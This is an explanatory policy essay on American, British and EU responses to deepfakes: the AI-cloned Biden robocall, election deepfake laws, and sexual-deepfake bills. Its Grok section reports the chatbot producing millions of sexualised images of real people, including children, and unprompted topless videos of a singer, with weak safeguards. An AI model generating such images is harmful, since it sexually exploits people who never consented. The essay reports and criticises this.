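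Kramer's conduct afterwards counts against him. When the story broke, he texted Carpenter a link to it with the message "shhhhhhh", and he later told Carpenter that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Carpenter said that Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Ramer (2025) reports in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* that prosecutors at the trial said Kramer had paid Carpenter through Kramer's father's account and invented a client's name when writing to a company that helped to send the calls. Kramer says he always meant to reveal himself after South Carolina's primary on 24 February, but Carpenter spoke to NBC the day before the primary, so nobody can check whether Kramer would have done so. A few weeks of secrecy would be consistent with a publicity stunt, but someone planning to confess would have wanted to keep the emails as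 proof.

Kramer also had a client who was challenging Biden for the nomination, Representative Dean Phillips. Phillips had paid him more than $250,000 around that time, according to NBC San Diego, to collect signatures to get Phillips on the ballot in other states. Phillips's campaign condemned the calls and denied knowing about them, and Kramer agreed that it had not known.

Kramer's explanation of the call changed. In CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won't 'get anywhere'* (2024), he said he had told Democrats not to vote in the Republican primary, but that was not the message in the recording. At trial, his lawyer described the call as commentary on the Democratic National Committee, which had refused to recognise New Hampshire's early primary. Sullivan told CyberScoop she thought he had invented the public-spirited motive to "cover his tracks".

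He may have wanted both to deceive voters and to cause a scandal about AI that would lead to regulation. The FCC found that he intended to deter people from voting, which doesn't rule out the second motive. But its order quotes his messages at length and cites nothing he said about regulation before the calls. Even if his account is true, he was not a policy entrepreneur, because he promoted no particular policy and only asked all regulators and platforms to act immediately. Other people had proposed more specific remedies in writing months earlier.

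### The ruling on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to get consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 16 November 2023, nine weeks before the Biden calls, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls and wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall within the Act. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general asked the FCC to confirm that the Act covers any technology that generates a human voice.

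The commissioners unanimously adopted the ruling on 2 February and published it six days later. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) treats a cloned voice as artificial because no person is speaking the words, even if the voice resembles a real person's or the software can respond as a live caller would. In 2020 the FCC had similarly held that a call with recorded clips remained a robocall even if a live operator chose which clip to play. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed the 2024 conclusion.

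The Biden calls made the FCC act sooner, as NBC reported, but the agency had already stated its view in November. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited the calls as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical".

The ruling added very little to the remedies for those calls. Kramer's message was a recording, so it counted as "prerecorded" under the 1991 Act whether a computer, an actor or Biden himself had produced the voice. In his statement, Starks mentioned a fine of more than $5 million that the FCC had imposed under the same Act for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020. The ruling is more useful against software that holds a conversation, since a company might have argued that such a call was neither artificial nor prerecorded. It also made suing easier for state attorneys general.

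The FCC's ruling left AI-voiced robocalls legal under the same restrictions as other robocalls, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), though many headlines called it a ban. FCC rules allow a few non-commercial recorded calls, including political ones, to home landlines without consent. An honest campaign can still use a cloned voice in some calls, so the ruling does little to restrict political speech.

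### The fines, the lawsuit and the acquittal

The FCC punished Kramer mainly for the false phone number. Its $6 million fine rests on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which prohibits spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm. Officials checked 3,000 of the calls, applied their usual $1,000 for each and doubled it because the conduct was deliberate, harmful and egregious:

3,000 calls × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

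The cloned voice helped show that Kramer meant to deceive people, but he would have broken the same law by reading the script himself. He faced action under four older kinds of law, none written for AI.

| Law | What it prohibits | Outcome for Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act (2009) | Spoofing with harmful intent | $6 million fine, which he said he would not pay |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | Most recorded or artificial-voice calls without consent | Civil judgment against him |
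| Voting Rights Act (1965) | Intimidating voters | Civil judgment against him |
| New Hampshire election crimes | Deceiving people out of voting; falsely posing as a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 charges |

The League of Women Voters and three voters brought the civil case against Kramer. He never appeared in court, so the judge ruled against him by default, awarded damages to the three voters and permanently barred him from making similar calls anywhere in the country. A default judgment is a weaker precedent than one reached after a contested trial, because nobody argued the other side.

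Kramer did contest the criminal charges, and a jury acquitted him on 13 June 2025. The trial combined cases from several counties and covered 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), the Associated Press inferred that jurors accepted these arguments. If so, the prosecution failed because of the unusual status of this primary and of Biden's candidacy, and the use of AI mattered little.

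The settlement with Lingo probably fits the harm best. The company paid $1 million and agreed to verify its customers' identities and follow strict rules for authenticating phone numbers. Lingo had vouched for Sullivan's number at the highest level of confidence the industry's system allows. If it had first checked whether the caller had a right to use the number, it could have stopped the calls or at least marked them as suspicious. Such checks work against every kind of spoofed fraud and only delay honest callers.

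### Public Citizen's petition

Federal law prohibits candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. In May 2023, eight months before the calls, Robert Weissman and Craig Holman, the president and lobbyist of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to state "in regulation or guidance" that this covered deepfakes in campaign advertisements. The FEC refused to invite comments on the request, as Common Dreams reported, and Weissman called on Congress and the states to act instead. Public Citizen submitted a fuller petition on 13 July, and this time the FEC took comments and received more than 2,000.

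The two sides remained divided after the robocall, as advocacy coalitions often do after such an event. Ten days after the call, the Institute for Free Speech asked the FEC in *REG 2023-02* (2024) to consider recent uses of AI in the campaign and to reject the petition.

In September 2024 the FEC adopted an interpretive rule, by five votes to one, instead of writing a new regulation. It explained that the existing law is "technology neutral" and so already applies to AI. Such a rule does not have the force of law, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. Public Citizen attacked the draft in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. Two commissioners who supported the rule, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), replied in their *Statement* that it gave "the sought-after clarity". They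 had a point, since Public Citizen's first petition had said that guidance would be enough.

Either version would have been hard to use against Kramer, because the law applies to candidates and people acting for them, and he said that he acted alone. Prosecutors would have had to show that Kramer, a contractor hired to collect signatures, was acting as Phillips's agent when he commissioned the call. Public Citizen itself had warned the FEC that the law was too narrow for the rule to be a "panacea".

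### The spread of state laws

States went further than either federal agency. Five already had laws on election deepfakes when Kramer made his calls. Texas and California passed theirs in 2019, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan followed in 2023. Public Citizen, which offered legislators a model bill, counted 20 states with such laws by the end of 2024 and 28 by the end of 2025, not counting laws on sexual deepfakes. Both Republican and Democratic legislatures passed them. Most require a label on deceptive AI-generated content about candidates, while a few, including Texas and Minnesota, prohibit some deepfakes in the weeks before an election.

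Kramer's calls probably sped up a campaign for these laws that was already spreading, much as they sped up a similar effort at the FCC. Kramer himself told a jury that they had probably spurred the laws. The calls gave sponsors a vivid example, and 15 states passed such laws in a single year, a large increase. But 2024 was also a presidential election year, with cheap new tools for imitating candidates, and some of the bills were introduced before the calls. Wisconsin legislators, for example, introduced theirs in November 2023, and it became law in March 2024.

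Labelling laws work better against careless or aggressive campaigns than against someone like Kramer, who used a woman's phone number to hide his identity and would not have disclosed that the message was fake. Texas's 2019 law would not have applied to the call because it covers only video. Minnesota's would have applied, and prosecutors would not have had to argue about whether Biden was a candidate, because it protects any real person depicted in a deepfake. But Kramer was already risking decades in prison under New Hampshire's existing laws, so one more offence might not have deterred him.

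### The court rulings against California's laws

California adopted the most ambitious laws, but they were struck down in court. In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such a video should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two bills that legislators had introduced in February, after the robocall but before the parody.

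One of them, AB 2839, let people sue anyone who knowingly distributed deceptive AI-generated content about candidates or elections in the months around a vote. Parody was lawful if it carried a label in type as large as any other text in the video. Kohls said the label would have filled the whole screen on his video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He temporarily left in place a requirement to disclose manipulation in audio-only messages, the part of the law that most closely fits the Biden robocall. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. He reasoned that the amendment generally protects even false political speech, and that California could have relied on less restrictive measures such as counter-speech and existing laws on defamation and fraud.

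The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down the same month because it was preempted by Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

These rulings do not bind courts elsewhere, and a law that only required a short label on paid advertisements would be easier to defend. Still, they show that a law can restrict much more than the harm that prompted it. Legislators had the example of a secret attempt to stop people voting, but the law they wrote also burdened obvious jokes about candidates.

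### What deepfakes did in the 2024 elections

Researchers who looked for election deepfakes in 2024 found fewer than many people had feared, and little sign that they changed results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases that Wired magazine had collected from around the world. In half of them, nobody was trying to deceive. Some candidates had used AI to translate their own speeches, for example, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid arrest. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a video, would have cost a modest amount. The sample included only cases that journalists had noticed, so it could have missed deepfakes in private messages and local races.

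The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation in that year's British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases had measurably affected the results, but warned that data on voters' behaviour were scarce. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections. That figure depends on what the fact-checkers chose to check and could recognise.

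Experiments help to explain the small effect. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans an invented scandal about a politician and found that a deepfake video was about as believable as the same story in text or audio. Deepfakes may therefore add little where older kinds of lies are already effective and easy to produce. Biden won the New Hampshire primary easily, but nobody knows how many recipients of Kramer's calls stayed home.

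During the campaign for the 2026 midterms, established political organisations published deepfakes under their own names. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, saying that every day of a government shutdown "gets better for us". Schumer had said this to a reporter, but not on camera, and the committee generated the footage with AI, which a small label disclosed. The next month Representative Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, released a video in which an imitation of Senator Jon Ossoff spoke invented lines about farmers. These videos are easier to regulate than the robocall because everyone knows who made them. But a law that only requires labels permits the Schumer video, and the FEC's interpretive rule is hard to apply to an advertisement that openly names its sponsor. The FEC also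 had too few members at the time to take enforcement action.

Supporters of the state laws reply that legislators should not wait for a stolen election before writing rules. A convincing fake on the eve of a vote leaves no time for a correction, and a national election would not be rerun because some voters believed a recording. They point to Slovakia, where fake audio of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote spread two days before the 2023 election, which his party lost. Researchers cannot say whether the audio affected the result, but that uncertainty is itself damaging in a close race. Public Citizen adds that voters who can't tell real messages from fake ones may lose faith in elections. The low count for 2024 may also be partly due to the new laws and the precautions technology companies promised that February.

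This is a good argument for acting early, but it does not settle how broad the laws should be. The worst thing about the New Hampshire call was its false claim about how voting works, which would have been as harmful in a stranger's voice. A state can prohibit deliberate lies about when, where and how people may vote, regardless of the technology used, and set a clear penalty that applies whether or not a party has approved its primary. The Supreme Court indicated in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law would not restrict parodies, but it also would not cover a fake confession by a candidate, which many supporters of deepfake laws fear most.

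## Sexual deepfakes, from Taylor Swift to Grok

A 2019 study classed 96 percent of deepfake videos as pornography made without the consent of the person shown, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. Campaigners had spent years seeking laws against sharing real nude photographs without consent, so they had bills, allies and well-rehearsed arguments when AI made fake ones easy to make. Three scandals between October 2023 and January 2026 drew attention to three American bills, the Take It Down Act, the DEFIANCE Act and the NO FAKES Act. Only the Take It Down Act has become law.

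### A decade of bills about real photographs

Holly Jacobs founded the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) in 2013, after someone posted intimate pictures of her online. Only a few states had a law against this at the time. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who later became the group's president, wrote a model statute that year for legislators to copy.

Franks disliked the usual name, "revenge porn", because many people who share such pictures want money, status or a laugh. The name implied that a prosecutor should have to prove that the accused meant to hurt the victim, whereas if the wrong is a breach of privacy, it is enough that the victim did not consent. The American Civil Liberties Union preferred laws that required proof of intent to harm, and in 2014 it sued on behalf of booksellers and publishers to stop Arizona from enforcing a broader one.

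By the middle of 2025 all fifty states had laws on sharing intimate images without consent, but Congress was slower to act. Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in 2016 to make it a federal crime, and senators including Kamala Harris and Amy Klobuchar sponsored similar bills in 2017 and 2019. None became law. Congress instead gave victims a right to sue when it renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022. It wrote that provision with real images in mind, and the National Association of Attorneys General considers it unsettled whether the right also covers fakes.

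Other legislators dealt with deepfakes directly. California passed a law in 2019 that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and in May 2023 Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to make sharing them a federal crime and to allow lawsuits. Both remedies had therefore been drafted before any of the three scandals. The federal bills did not make platforms remove images, but copyright law offered a precedent. Since 1998 it has given websites a strong reason to take down copied works when the owner complains, and some victims used it against stolen selfies. Someone shown in a deepfake usually can't do the same, because she doesn't own the copyright in the image.

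### Two schools in October 2023

In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into nudes. Francesca Mani, who was 14, and her mother, Dorota, thought the school had treated the incident too lightly. In January 2024 they went to Washington to support Morelle's bill, which had been introduced eight months earlier.

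Also in October 2023, a classmate in Aledo, Texas, made similar images of Elliston Berry, another 14-year-old, and several of her friends, and spread them on Snapchat. Berry's mother asked Snapchat to remove the images, but they stayed up for about nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company.

The students who made the images did much the same thing at both schools, but the families emphasised different failures. The Manis complained about weak punishment, which suited existing proposals to criminalise the conduct and let victims sue. Berry's family complained that a company had ignored them, so a removal deadline was the natural remedy. Cruz and Klobuchar included one in the Take It Down Act, which they introduced in June 2024. The Texas case therefore seems to have added a provision to the older proposals as well as drawing attention to them.

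Neither case alone was much of a focusing event, because the news took several weeks to spread from local families to the national press. But similar reports kept coming. In March 2024 at least 22 students at one Illinois high school learned that deepfakes of them were circulating, according to a later speech by Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat (Congressional Record, 2026). As with the spills that followed the Exxon Valdez, repetition probably mattered more than any single incident.

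### Taylor Swift and the right to sue

AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift began to spread on X, formerly Twitter, on 24 January 2024. One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account responsible. X then blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days, which also hid ordinary posts about her. The incident fit Birkland's definition much better than the school cases did, because the news broke everywhere at once and other women could see that the same might happen to them.

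Six days later, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Durbin's office cited the Swift images in its summary of the bill. On the same day, the Sexual Violence Prevention Association thanked the senators for working with it on the draft (*The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). Less than a week would have been a short time for a joint draft, so work on it may have begun earlier. The bill also built on the 2022 right to sue over real images, as Robertson (2024) pointed out in The Verge. The Swift images probably influenced the bill's timing more than its text.

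The current version would allow suits against anyone who knowingly makes a sexual deepfake intending to share it, shares it, or asks for and receives it, if they knew or recklessly ignored that the person shown did not consent. It would also cover someone who makes an image without planning to share it, if harm was likely. Victims could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, and could sue under a pseudonym. They would have ten years to sue from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Most state laws on election deepfakes rely on labels, but a label does little to help a girl whose classmates are sharing a realistic fake nude of her.

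A right to sue is most useful against someone who can be identified and has money. According to the bill's own findings, victims may be unable to discover who made an image, and a teenager who is identified may be unable to pay damages. Still, a court could order an identified creator to delete the image, and the prospect of a $150,000 judgment might deter some adults.

In June 2024, Durbin asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote (*Unanimous Consent Request*, Congressional Record, 2024). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected that it was too broad. The Senate passed the bill unanimously the next month, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

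### Why the Take It Down Act passed

The Take It Down Act makes two main changes to federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image or "digital forgery" of an identifiable person in certain circumstances. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for one of a minor. The second requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains.

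The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions come from the bills of 2016 to 2019 and compromise on the old argument over motive. According to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, a prosecution over an adult's image requires either intent to cause harm or actual harm, including psychological harm. Prosecutors can therefore charge an abuser who says he was only joking, but not a publisher who neither intended nor caused harm.

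The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, too late for the House to act. In 2025 both chambers passed it by the end of April, the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The politics had become more favourable. Republicans now controlled both chambers, Cruz chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, and Melania Trump had made it her cause. The problem had been recognised and the bill written months earlier, and no new scandal on the scale of the Swift images explains why it passed in 2025.

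Outside groups helped advance the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which also campaigns against pornography in general, reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the White House invited NCOSE staff to the signing in recognition of their advocacy.

### The NO FAKES Act and the entertainment industry

The NO FAKES Act started with music. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake's and the Weeknd's voices. That October, about a week before the Westfield case, Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Thom Tillis and Klobuchar published a draft that would give everyone control over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. They introduced it as a bill in July 2024 and again in April 2025, with support from record companies, film studios and the actors'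 union. The right would work much like property, in that a singer could license it to a studio and her heirs could control it after her death.

The No Fakes Act was first proposed for a different problem. Record companies wanted to stop unlicensed songs, and studios and actors wanted clear rules about who could copy a performance. By the time the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026, its subject had widened. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) described it as a bill on "nonconsensual images" and reported that platforms would have to remove deepfakes unless the person portrayed had licensed them. In the entertainment press, Manfredi's *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (2026) described it as a crackdown on unauthorised deepfakes generally. Sexual deepfakes gave the bill more sympathetic victims than wealthy recording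 artists.

Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put a platform's maximum liability at $750,000 per work and reported that platforms would have to monitor for replicas as well as answer complaints. A few senators raised free speech concerns but expected to resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted by early December.

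### Grok's three million images

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 also owned X. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge found that Grok's new video feature produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. In *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence that had lobbied for the Take It Down Act, predicted the abuse that followed. The article said the journalist had contrasted Grok with video generators from Google and OpenAI, which had safeguards against such videos.

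Users could also give Grok instructions in public by mentioning its account on X, which would post an image in reply. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress other people surged. From then until 8 January Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times its total for the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

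The New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that Musk had sued in 2023, used a broader definition that included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period and classed about 65 percent as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to roughly 4.6 million images, that gives:

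101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

With only 101 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. The larger uncertainty is how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Both methods looked only at what an image showed, so neither total is a count of victims. Even a small fraction of either total would be a great deal of abuse. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

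Eight days after Musk's post, X limited image generation to paying users. Six days later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people after that. NCOSE's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* reported that the tool could still strip people to a bikini, both in the app and within X, when NCOSE tested it in the United States on 16 January.

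Musk held users responsible, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Lawyers disagreed about how much of the content was illegal. CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire* quoted Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who said that an image of a person in a bikini may not count as an "intimate visual depiction", which normally requires nudity or sexual fluids. Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* reported that Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, thought many of the skimpier bikini pictures could qualify. She urged victims to request removal anyway, because platforms would have reason to remove doubtful pictures to avoid a fine. But the platforms' duty to remove pictures on request did not begin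 until May, and the criminal provisions already in force targeted the users who asked for the images, not xAI.

On 13 January 2026 Durbin told the Senate about Grok and asked it to pass the DEFIANCE Act again, which the Senate did without objection. He suggested that the bill would let victims sue X for its failure to act, but the text doesn't clearly allow that. It covers "any person" who knowingly produces or discloses a forgery, and a company can be a person in law. But X could argue that only the user knew what the picture was and whether its subject had agreed. The bill also keeps much of the 2022 law's definition of an intimate image, so it might not help the women whom Grok depicted in bikinis.

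The Senate had passed almost the same proposal in 2024, so the Grok scandal did not need to change many minds there. It had less effect in the House, where the bill was still stalled on 17 November, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Hilton said that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her existed online. The House had still not voted in early December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, Fight for the Future blames Speaker Mike Johnson, who decides what reaches the floor, and warns that supporters will have to start again if the session ends without a vote. OpenAI and Microsoft support the bill, so industry-wide opposition is not an obvious explanation for the delay.

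### How Britain and the EU responded

British and European authorities could act against the platform sooner because they already had laws on how large online services manage illegal content. Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). X's first answer had not satisfied it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including before they make significant changes to a service, and to remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Nine months later Ofcom was still issuing updates on the case, most recently in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). By then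 it was also warning X about hate and terrorist material (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

The Online Safety Act covers Grok's public account more easily than its private app. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) sets out the limits of the regulator's powers over chatbots. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for services where users share content with one another, so an image that a chatbot makes privately for one person can fall outside most of it. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation. Data protection law applies more naturally to the tool itself, because digitally undressing someone requires processing their photograph.

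Parliament had also already passed a law against making the images. In September 2024 Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to criminalise creating sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without consent. The government included a version of her proposal in a data law of June 2025, but had not brought the offence into force when the Grok scandal began. The scandal ended that delay, and the offence took effect unchanged on 6 February 2026.

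The British government announced a ban on "nudification" tools in December 2025, weeks before the Grok scandal. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, reports doubts about whether the ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that platforms use hash matching, in which software compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

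The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January, under the Digital Services Act. EU countries must also make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027, under a directive the Commission proposed in March 2022.

The European Commission's draft amendments to the EU's AI Act, published in November 2025, did not include a ban on nudifier apps. The Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations that followed the Grok scandal, and Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that it would apply from December 2026. Of all the measures described here, this ban is the most likely to have resulted from the scandal itself, although the amendments also gave legislators a convenient place to put it. As in Britain, there is a question about chatbots with many uses.

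### Following one image from creation to removal

Suppose that in January 2026 a user asked Grok to undress a colleague in a photograph, and Grok posted the result. Each law would have applied at a different point if it had been in force.

| What happens | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE Act (not law) | NO FAKES Act (not law) | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok makes the image | No duty on the tool | Victim could sue the user | Mainly concerns tools designed to make unlicensed replicas | Crime for the user in England and Wales; EU ban on nudifier apps |
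| Grok's account posts it | Crime for the user, if the image is explicit enough | Victim could sue the user, and perhaps xAI | Victim could sue, with no need to show nudity | X should have assessed the risk beforehand |
| Other users copy it | Publishing a copy can also be a crime | Victim could sue each of them | Platforms would have to look for copies | Platforms must limit the spread of illegal images |
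| The victim reports it | Platform has 48 hours | Court could order deletion | Platform would have to remove it | Platform must remove illegal images quickly |
| The image is gone | User may face prison; no new right to sue | $150,000 or more for the victim | Damages for the victim | Possible fine for the platform |

The Take It Down Act would have helped in the Texas school case by cutting a nine-month wait to two days. It would have done less in New Jersey, where students shared the pictures with each other and public websites had little to remove. The removal rule would have made no difference to the most-viewed Swift post, which X took down in about 17 hours, well within the legal limit, but after more than 45 million views.

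The weakness is clearer in Grok's case. CCDH estimated that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it could have made about 550,000 more in the 48 hours X has to deal with one request. A rule that depends on each victim finding and reporting each image cannot keep up. It also does nothing about images that users generate in a private app and keep.

The NO FAKES Act would probably help women in the bikini pictures more than either of the bills written for victims of sexual abuse, because it doesn't depend on nudity. However, a rule about every realistic replica also affects parodies, documentaries and news. The bill has exceptions for these, but a cautious platform's software may not recognise them.

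The best remedy is a safeguard that stops the tool from making the picture. This was plainly feasible, since competitors already had such safeguards and X's own restrictions sharply reduced the number of images. None of the three American bills clearly requires this of a general chatbot. The Deepfake Liability Act, which Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced weeks before the scandal, comes closer. As Deseret News (2025) explained, a platform would keep its Section 230 protection from lawsuits only if it met a duty of care and had a process for removing such content. Jain thought that Section 230 might not protect X anyway, because its own chatbot had helped to create the images.

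Minnesota has gone furthest by banning nudification technology, with a bill first introduced in 2025. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick, who writes about technology law and thinks Grok's makers deserve public shame, nonetheless called the statute badly drafted, overbroad and clearly unconstitutional. The drafting problem is real, since software that can put a stranger in a bikini can also help a shop display swimwear on a consenting model. A duty to take reasonable precautions against undressing real people would be easier to defend than a ban based on what a tool can do.

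### The case against quick removal

Civil liberties groups objected to the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule before it passed. A person requesting removal must identify the image, sign the request and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform doesn't have to hear from whoever posted it. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but a platform that leaves an illegal one up can be fined. The safest course for a company is therefore to remove whatever anyone complains about, including news photographs, lawful pornography and satire. The interviewer in a Lawfare podcast on the bill also raised concerns about censorship and excessive enforcement. Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

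CCRI had sought a federal criminal law for a decade, but it too had serious doubts about this Act. It supported punishing people who publish the images, but thought the removal rule was open to misuse because it had too few safeguards against false complaints. It feared that a flood of false complaints would slow the response to real victims. It also saw a possible loophole in the criminal part, which makes an exception for people who publish intimate images of themselves. An abuser who appears in a video alongside his victim might try to use that exception. CCRI also warned that platforms friendly with the administration might feel safe ignoring the law, because only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce the removal rule. Jain raised this possibility about Musk during the Grok scandal, noting that Trump had dismissed the FTC's Democratic commissioners.

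Supporters reply that a victim can't wait months for a judge while strangers copy the picture, and that the Act covers a much narrower class of material than copyright law does. A platform can often recognise a nude image at a glance, but may have to investigate who owns a song to assess a copyright claim. The supporters have the better argument on speed. But a fast rule could still let the person who posted an image contest its removal afterwards, and could penalise knowingly false requests. Copyright law has both protections, and neither would have delayed the removal of Berry's pictures by a day.

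The DEFIANCE Act attracts much less of this criticism because a court hears both sides before anyone pays. Fight for the Future, which campaigns against internet censorship, considers it safe for free speech and cites an endorsement by Jain's organisation. Critics of the 48-hour rule were therefore not opposed to all regulation of deepfakes. The bill avoids most of the risk of wrongful removal, but lawsuits are more expensive than takedown requests and much slower.

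### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms' removal duties took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after Trump signed the Act. The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that the FTC had sent reminders the week before to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. The FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to remove images or offer no way to request it. The penalty is $53,088 per violation. The FTC's suggestions for platforms include numbering each request and updating the victim on its progress, which might have spared Berry's family some of their nine months of uncertainty.

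The FTC's first warnings under the Take It Down Act went to 12 companies that offer AI tools for altering images, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement*. The Act deals awkwardly with these tools. In its template letter for "nudify" services, the FTC complains that a company has no process for people to request the removal of images from its platform. It doesn't order the company to stop making the images, because the Act's platform rules don't require this. The FTC adds that the letter is not a formal finding of a violation.

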